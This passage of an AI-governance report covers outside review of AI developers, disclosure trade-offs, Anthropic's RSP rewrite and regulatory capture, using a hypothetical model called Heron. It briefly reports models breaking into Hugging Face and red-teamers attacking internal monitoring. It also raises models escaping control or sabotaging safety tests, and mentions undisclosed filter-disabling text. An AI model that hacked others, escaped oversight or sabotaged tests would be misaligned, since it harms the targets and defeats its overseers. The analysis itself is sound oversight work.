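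OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic has concentrated its broadest access in one team, while OpenAI has divided the work among four organizations. A team with broad access can follow a problem from one part of the company to another. If Heron's filters failed on a contractor platform, the team could examine the filters, the contracts and the access logs. Four organizations are less likely to have the same blind spots, but a problem may fall outside all of their scopes. OpenAI could reduce this danger by publishing the scopes, so that readers could see which subjects none of the four had covered.

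Being able to request a delay gives OpenAI less power than a veto would, but a delay could still matter if a critical review came out after customers had started using the model. Assessors can limit the damage by stating when they finished, how long the company asked them to wait and why.

### What to disclose about internal use

Models that a company uses only internally are well suited to private review because outsiders can't test them. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 things, in four categories, that a developer should disclose about models it uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or running its own systems.

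| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose | Main risk of disclosing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; test scores; the share of internal computing that these models use | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert checks | Rivals learn the company's working methods |
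| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers or a misaligned model may evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behavior | The company may avoid looking for problems |

For most of these disclosures, the public would get a summary, while trusted outsiders and regulators would get the details. A developer might say publicly that it uses a model called Heron to write training data, but tell only a reviewer which data and how much freedom Heron has. It could tell auditors immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It would report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

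Charnock and colleagues also give examples of outside reviewers using private access to find faults. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found weaknesses in unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the filters.

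### Proposals for regular audits

Companies have mostly set the terms of these reviews one contract at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard system in which auditors would check a company's claims, safeguards and decision-making, as well as its individual models. They could see governance records and interview staff. Heron's auditor could therefore ask the chief executive why the biologist's objection had not changed the decision.

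The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a general starting point for developers of the most capable models. The near-term goal for the leading companies is the next level, where auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organization. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technology or organization to reach either of the top two levels.

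To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to certain auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Each report would state the conditions under which its findings held. If an audit found that Heron's filters worked and the developer replaced them a week later, that finding would expire automatically.

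Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. A separate body, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI companies and could gain work from such a system. This is a reason to examine their case for more audits carefully, though the proposed restrictions would also apply to their own organizations.

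In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' safety practices. The original bill would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

AB 1405, from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out AI audits under state law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to the agency. Enrollment would make auditors easier to hold to account, but would not show that they were competent. Lawmakers had until August 31, 2026 to pass either bill, so developers should check the outcome before planning around them.

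### Objections to relying on private reviewers

Reviewers usually have access only because a company chose to give it. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A reviewer that wants another invitation may also soften its criticism. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because METR sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and received much greater access in October. But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The company's willingness to accept criticism would face a harder test if a reviewer concluded that it should withdraw its best-selling model. A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers, would make reviewers less dependent on the company's goodwill.

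A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose reviewers write 100 reviews, 30 of them seriously critical, and companies block 20 of the critical ones. The public sees 80 reviews, 10 of them critical, and concludes that reviewers find serious problems 12.5% of the time instead of 30%. If companies had to announce each review when it began, readers could at least count the missing ones, as they can with unpublished trials in a medical register.

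Few organizations can do this work. METR has a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An organization that reviews several companies can usefully compare them, but an error in its methods could affect its judgment of all of them. Companies could help by occasionally giving a second team the same material and publishing any difference between the two conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist groups could also work together, so that no single organization would need every kind of expertise.

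Companies can also use confidentiality to hide material that is merely embarrassing. Reviewers can make this harder by describing what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the redacted material, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and stated that none of it affected METR's conclusions. METR made a similar statement about the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, with exceptions that it marked in the text. Even readers who trust the reviewer should be more cautious about a review like November's, which is missing the most informative evidence.

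In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside evaluation but argues that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify a company's claims. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. If the evidence stays secret, the public has to rely on experts' unexplained judgment, and other researchers can't use the evidence to develop better standards.

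Her objection applies more to questions of interpretation than to questions of fact. A private reviewer can check whether Heron's filters were running in May, or whether forty novices took part in the trial, and most experts would accept the answer. But experts could disagree about whether the trial shows that Heron is safe enough to sell. The developer should therefore publish as much of the evidence behind such judgments as it safely can, and rely on private review mainly for facts that it can't reveal.

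### Signs of a review that is independent in name only

A reader can often judge a reviewer's independence from the terms of the review and the way the company reports it. These are warning signs:

- The company can block the review, or nobody states whether it can.
- The reviewer saw only documents that the company had written for the review, and could not choose what to test or whom to interview.
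- The reviewer depends on the company for much of its income, or its staff own shares in the company or expect to work there.
- The company publicizes favorable reviews but does not announce reviews when they begin.
- The published review doesn't explain what kind of material is missing or whether it affected the conclusions.
- The reviewer never disagrees with the company on anything that would cost it money or delay a release.

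A single sign of bias does not prove that a reviewer was biased. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, for example, but METR disclosed this at the top of the page, along with how little it had seen and what had changed before publication.

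## Vague commitments and regulatory capture

Publishing a procedure can do harm even if no attacker learns anything from it. A company that must obey its published rules has a reason to promise less. Governments may also copy those rules into law, which would let the industry write much of its own regulation.

### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose Heron's developer could commit in its framework either to repeating the novice trial with at least 200 people before every release or to "appropriate human testing". If it had recruited only 150 people by the release date, it would break the law under the first wording but could argue under the second that 150 was appropriate.

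Little in California's SB 53 discourages companies from making vague commitments. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This makes precise promises even riskier for companies, because a journalist with a leaked memo can show that 150 is less than a promised 200, but would struggle to show that a test was not "appropriate".

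The fine itself is a weak incentive. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If Heron's developer saw a 10% chance of missing its 200-person target and a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most $50,000. It would probably worry more about bad press and the cost of an investigation. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the incentive considerably. Its fines would be up to $1 million per day, so a breach that lasted three months could cost about $90 million.

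### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

The best test of this idea is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company published less than two months after SB 53 took effect. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, compares it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to unacceptable risk | An implied promise to pause development and release | No promise to pause |
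| Protecting model weights from hackers backed by a state | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that could replace a junior AI researcher | A promise to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable | No such promise; a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" at a higher threshold |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
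| Future safety work | Safeguards to finish before models reached the next level | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
| Regular reports on overall risk | No such promise | One every three to six months |

The old promises were weaker than they looked. From its second version, Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with a lower level of protection and adds more if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

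Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable." It says they are not hard commitments, though missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists several of the goals with their dates. Anthropic aimed to have a policy roadmap for governments by July 1, 2026. By January 1, 2027, it aimed to have "world-class" internal teams attacking its own safeguards and to be "moving towards" monitoring all of its internal AI development.

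A goal can be as precise as a commitment. Anthropic's goal of publishing a policy roadmap nearly is, because an outsider could check in July whether the company had done so. But nobody could easily prove that the company was not "moving towards" something, whether it called that a goal or a promise.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was competition. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its other reason was that the old policy gave it a motive to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold even if it had, because Anthropic would then have to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause.

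Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller defense. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because that goal was difficult but achievable. He did not think the next set of requirements was achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed hackers by then without something close to a pause. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments about its models, but he felt pressure to make them.

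He now hopes companies will compete on the quality of their risk reports, which outsiders can compare, rather than on the wording of their policies. He concedes that the new policy's text does not force a company to write a good report.

His account complicates the argument that strict promises are better. A developer bound by a strict promise may weaken its tests instead. If Heron's developer had to stop all work whenever a model crossed the biology threshold, it would have a strong motive to run a small trial and little motive to listen to the biologist.

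Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit it would not pause than to retain a promise it would break or escape, and they valued the new reports on models used internally. But they warned that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their policies without adding transparency.

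They also suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. This is a good point, because competition makes it much harder to promise a pause than a board vote.

Mowshowitz was harsher, complaining that precise language had become vague throughout and that Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had made a "strong argument". In his view, the old safety levels had constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its word. He concluded that the new policy was a plan that required readers to trust Anthropic.

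### Whether the law caused the change

Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had turned commitments into goals to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The rewrite came soon after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with that explanation. However, Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Anthropic had also loosened some of its rules in 2024 after breaking them, when no such law existed.

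Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 is evidence both against and for the legal explanation. Having that document meant the company could have kept strict promises in its voluntary policy with less legal risk. But it also lets the company keep its more demanding promises outside the part of the law that would make them binding.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an October exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker framework alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the compliance framework and the February rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Someone who wants flexibility may well want to avoid legal penalties, but Amodei's defense was not an admission that he wanted to avoid them.

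TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* reports that OpenAI also published a document of this kind, a Frontier Governance Framework mapped to SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Two leading companies now have separate documents for legal purposes. They may be trying to limit their liability, or they may simply find it easier to address a statute in a document that follows its list of topics.

Legal risk is therefore only a suspected cause of the February changes. SaferAI's scores from December 2025 would allow a better test. Researchers could score the same twelve companies again on only the criteria that reward measurable promises, then compare the companies that SB 53 covers with those too small for it. If only the covered companies' commitments had become vaguer, the law would be the most likely explanation.

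### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry over the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can give them things they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors.

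Companies tend to win these contests because each has a lot at stake. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers 50 cents each and gives five companies an extra $10 million each. Each company will pay a lobbyist to support the rule, but few customers will spend an evening opposing it to save 50 cents.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars were too quick to diagnose capture, so they set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser must explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to plausibly cause it. Lobbying alone does not meet the test, and neither does a rule that companies like. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where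 the public would be better off with none.

In AI policy, people on opposite sides accuse each other of capture. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked 2025 draft that blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that some companies were exaggerating the danger to burden their rivals. Safety advocates usually complain instead that companies use their influence to weaken the rules.

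The second worry was the more common one in an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts were mainly concerned that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

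| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, where officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture, or influence over news coverage | 7 |

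These numbers measure what a small group of experts believed, not how often each channel changed a law. The study also predates SB 53. Even so, it helps explain why publishing a framework could both increase and reduce a company's influence over officials. The framework gives them a ready-made agenda, but publishing it also makes it harder for the company to control what they learn.

### When company documents become the template for law

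Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other leading companies already followed. Karnofsky had hoped from the start that regulation would build on company practices. He said policymakers care a great deal about feasibility, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do.

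When lawmakers write existing industry practice into law, they know that companies can comply, and a company can no longer quietly abandon the practice. But lawmakers who start from the industry's documents may never consider a safeguard that no company has tried.

Lobbying also narrowed SB 53 itself, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A California Assembly list of amendments shows that lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covers. A state department would instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature, a slower way to keep up with AI.

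This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than most accusations of capture in AI, though it would count only as weak capture. Companies lobbied, and the bill changed in their favor. It's harder to show that the public lost out, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and might have vetoed this one too. The industry was also divided, since Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

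Anthropic went further in 2026 and drafted a federal bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him describing the draft as a translation of those proposals into legislative language, which Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices.

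The draft would override some state AI laws. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Politico noted that this wording mirrored California's laws, but in SB 53 the numbers help define the risks that companies must prepare for, while in Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could act. Suppose officials learned that Heron would probably help someone build a weapon within two years. Under SB 53, the developer should already have assessed that risk. Under the draft, it could argue that the danger was not imminent and keep selling the model.

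Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others, but that passing nothing might be just as good because the draft would override so much state law.

Four days after Politico's story, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Congress has not passed the draft, so this was an attempt at influence that does not meet the stricter test for capture.

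### Too much detail for regulators to use

Companies can also gain influence by giving officials more material than they can process. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), she and two colleagues studied about ninety EPA air pollution rules and found that industry supplied about 81% of the public comments, compared with about 4% from public interest groups. An official who must answer every technical objection in those comments may find it easier to soften the rule.

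AI is different because few companies build the most capable models. Suppose ten developers each publish seven system cards and risk reports a year, at 150 pages each, for a total of 10,500 pages. An official who carefully reads 40 pages a day would need about 260 working days, or one year, so a state could hire one person to read everything.

Checking the claims would take far more people. The official might read on page 90 that Heron's filters block 99% of dangerous questions, but would need access to the filters and a good set of test questions to verify it. A company could exploit this by publishing many results that take a lot of work to check and hiding the few that matter among them. Regulators can counter this by requiring the most important figures in a fixed format, so that they can compare companies and use their limited testing time on unusual results.

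### When officials depend on company experts

Officials may also come to see the problem as the companies do, because the companies employ most of the people who understand it. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as relying on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, and on government bodies to verify their claims. How well those bodies can do this depends on the government's own experts.

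The report's list of 18 writers and advisers shows how small this group of experts is. By the time Carnegie published the report in November 2026, one of them had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' confidential summaries of their internal risks. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and nothing suggests that future employers influenced it. The third move probably made California less dependent on the companies.

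The public also depended on voluntary disclosure to learn of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI chose to reveal it. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law it had once opposed to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

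One concern is that the regulation OpenAI requested from California would hurt its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted lighter rules. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged him to exempt smaller developers from duplicative state rules to keep California's AI industry vibrant.

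Kimura added that the proposed protections might also be necessary, and both possibilities could be true. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, so a new startup would not be affected unless lawmakers extended the new rules to it. The amendment OpenAI requested would also burden OpenAI itself. The request does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that the amendment would harm the public.

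A less obvious concern is that OpenAI chose the definition of a serious incident, proposing that it cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the July break-in well but would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests. California might still adopt it because nobody else had offered one. An expert who doesn't work for a large developer would be more likely to notice what it leaves out.

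### Why secrecy could make capture worse

None of this shows that companies should keep their procedures private. Officials would still need to know how Heron's developer tests for biological risks. If the developer had published nothing, they would have to ask it in a private meeting, where no rival, academic or former employee could contradict its account. Nine of the experts in the interview study were already worried about companies controlling what officials learn, and secrecy would make that easier.

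In one small example, only a few congressional offices could judge Anthropic's draft bill while it was confidential, and they had asked Anthropic for help because they wanted bill text. Once the draft was public, critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act within days, and Anthropic promised changes. A developer that wants governments to treat its published procedures as expert advice should therefore publish its proposed legislation too.

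Publishing a company's framework gives critics a chance to object to it, but lawmakers may still use it as a template because it's the most detailed document available.

### Which safeguards answer which problem

California is now considering recommendations, announced on November 18, 2026 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own. Companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

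Four outside advisers, three of them academics, helped with the recommendations, which are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

People often propose three safeguards, which help with different problems: state minimums, public comment on draft rules, and competition among outside reviewers.

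| Problem | State-set minimums | Public comment | Competing reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promises | Strong: a company can't promise less than the minimum | Some: readers can point out loose wording | Little, if reviewers only check what the company promised |
| Company documents as the template | Strong, unless the state copies them | Some: critics can propose alternatives | Little |
| Too much detail | Some: the state can require a short, fixed format | Little: comments add more to read | Strong: reviewers can check the claims that matter |
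| Reliance on company experts | Little: someone still has to write the minimums | Some: outsiders can correct errors | Strong, if companies don't control them |

A legal minimum would remove much of the incentive to be vague. If California required a novice trial with at least 200 people, Heron's developer would gain nothing by promising "appropriate" testing. Companies might otherwise promise only the minimum, so the state could let them set more ambitious goals without a penalty for missing them, provided they promptly announced and explained each miss.

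Minimum requirements can go out of date, as the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. If they apply to all AI companies, as California's recommendations propose, they could also create the moat that Kimura described. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by basing the requirements on what a company's models can do, so that a startup with a harmless model would face few of them.

Public comment works best if officials publish their reasons with the final rule and someone pays for independent experts to take part. Otherwise, companies are likely to send most of the comments, as the air pollution study found.

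Competing reviewers would reduce officials' reliance on any one source of expertise. California has enacted SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on registering auditors. OpenAI supported bills of this kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. But a developer may still look for a lenient reviewer, and Anthropic's draft bill would not prevent this. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

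An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with regulators to change this for a random group of factories. The regulators assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

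Auditors can measure smoke from a chimney much more easily than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking would be harder in AI. California could still copy the other two parts by collecting fees from developers and choosing the reviewers itself.

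## Deciding what to publish, item by item

Heron's developer must now decide what to do with the files from its review. It can publish each item immediately, publish it later, show it only to a private-access reviewer or a regulator, or withhold it. State law sets minimums for a few items but leaves most of the choices to the developer.

### A rule for weighing a disclosure

Disclosing an item can help someone find a mistake in it, but it can also help someone game the review or misuse the model. Disclosure is worthwhile when

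p × d × L > g × H + c

where:

- p is the chance that the item contains a serious error
- d is the added chance that disclosure gets the error found and fixed
- L is the loss that fixing it avoids
- g is the added chance that disclosure enables gaming or misuse
- H is the loss from that gaming or misuse
- c is the other costs, such as staff time and lost commercial advantage

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose L and H are both 100, because a missed error and a leaked weakness could both end with someone using Heron to help build a weapon. Suppose also that p is 0.2 and c is 1. For its decision rules, the developer estimates that d is 0.3 and g is 0.01. The benefit of publishing them is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 and the downside is 0.01 × 100 + 1 = 2, so the developer should publish them.

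| Disclosure (invented figures) | d | g | Benefit | Cost | Answer | Change in g that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the decision rules | 0.3 | 0.01 | 6 | 2 | Yes | A rise above 0.05 |
| Publish the exact test items | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 21 | No | A fall below 0.01 |
| Show the test items to a private reviewer | 0.25 | 0.01 | 5 | 2 | Yes | A rise above 0.04 |

The break-even value of g is (p × d × L − c) / H. For the decision rules, g would have to be more than five times the developer's estimate to reverse the answer. It could be that high if the rules included the number of blocked questions that gets a customer suspended, so the developer should keep that number with its safeguard settings.

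The case against publishing the test items is much stronger. Even if publication were certain to expose and fix any error, the benefit would be 20 and the cost 21. The developer could still publish the harmless tasks after it stops using them. If g then fell to 0.005 and d stayed at 0.1, the benefit would be 2 and the cost 1.5.

One reviewer is more likely to get an error fixed than the whole public, because the reviewer has the answers, the raw data and an obligation to check them, while nobody has to read a published list. But each added reviewer raises the risk of a leak. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking the tasks and any leak causes the full loss, five reviewers bring g to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 0.049. That is enough to reverse the answer unless the extra reviewers also find more errors.

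A developer's opinion of its own work can also determine whether publishing seems worthwhile. If it puts p at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the benefit of publishing its decision rules falls to 1.5, and the drawbacks outweigh it. The most confident developers would therefore publish the least, whether or not their confidence was justified, so an outsider should check the estimate of p. For a long risk report, 0.2 does not look too high. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February 2026 report, and METR found that the report's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion.

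### Estimating the benefits and costs

Finding an error reduces harm only if someone fixes it, so d depends on both steps. If outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing an error that staff would miss, and the developer has a 50% chance of then fixing it, d is 0.3.

A reviewer can make a fix more likely by following up. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also promised a further update if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Anthropic therefore knew that METR would compare the new text with what it had been led to expect.

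Staff time is probably a small part of c. Belfield argues that companies already hold the information they would share about a large training run, so writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. Charnock and colleagues expect that most of the expense of reporting on internal models will be in setting up the process, and that later reports will be comparatively cheap. Neither paper includes measurements of these costs. The commercial cost could be much larger if a report helps a rival catch up.

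### Estimating the risk of misuse

The closest precedent for this rule comes from a debate about publishing AI research. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that those arguments might not apply to AI.

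A developer deciding whether to publish an item can ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could use it to build and spread a fix. The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. That group is very large for the text that switches off Heron's filters, because anyone can paste it into a chat window.

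Whether a flaw can be fixed matters just as much. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks. Heron's developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can fix the filters for everyone at once. A company cannot update copies of its model that people have already downloaded, so its position is closer to that of the locks' owner.

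Researchers sometimes justify publishing a dangerous result by saying that another team will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The secret cryptography findings show how these factors can conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and they point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Others may therefore find similar attacks, so publication would add less risk. But many systems would remain exposed during the slow move to new algorithms, so even a modest g is a strong reason to withhold the methods.

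There is some direct evidence that publishing technical details speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. This supports caution about publishing the filter-disabling text and the safeguard settings, but it has little bearing on whether to name the people who approve a release.

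The legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that public disclosure helps defenders more when many outside users need protection, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them all install a defense. But in Heron's case, only a few companies need to fix their filters, and the developer can call each of them. A private warning would achieve most of what publication could, so publishing the text immediately would add little benefit.

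Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarizes Swire's argument that secrecy also helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works. An attacker loses an account with each probe for Heron's suspension limit, so that setting is more worth hiding than the topics the filters cover.

### Heron's ten items

The developer could reasonably make the following choices.

| Item | Choice | Reason |
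|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers and their powers | Publish now, with the executives' names and other reviewers' roles | Readers can see who could have stopped the release, and attackers learn nothing useful |
| Thresholds | Publish now, before testing | Readers can catch loose wording before the developer has a reason to prefer one meaning |
| Threat descriptions | Publish an outline now; show the detailed steps to a private reviewer | The outline shows which dangers the developer considered, but the steps could guide an attacker |
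| Test methods | Publish now | Outsiders can spot a weak design, and the method is little help in cheating without the tasks |
| Exact test items | Show to a private reviewer now; publish the harmless ones later | Someone could train a model on the tasks while they are in use |
| Results | Publish now, without the scores for each dangerous step | Readers can compare the scores with the threshold |
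| Reasons for the decision | Publish now with redactions; show the full text to a private reviewer | Outsiders can challenge the reasoning, and the reviewer can say whether the missing parts matter |
| Dissents | Publish now, without names | Readers learn which judgments were close |
| Safeguard settings | Show only to a private reviewer or regulator; publish error rates | Attackers could use the settings directly, but not the error rates |
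| The text that switches off the filters | Withhold from the public; warn affected companies and announce that it exists | The companies can fix their filters before attackers learn the text |

A threat description can be specific without being dangerous. Anthropic describes a hypothetical team with resources such as millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The team uses a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists and makes a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The description contains no pathogen or laboratory method, but it is specific enough for a reader to argue that the team should be smaller or the threshold lower.

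The developer could publish one redacted test item straight away. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes an example. The question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen, the characteristic to be enhanced and the steps redacted. It still shows how much detail a good answer needs, and a note gives its difficulty as the 54th percentile of the test. Without that note, a developer could pick an unusually hard item and make the whole test look more demanding than it was.

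Under the standard, a developer that leaves out sensitive details should show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. Heron's reviewer could confirm, for instance, that the planning tasks covered every major stage of making a weapon.

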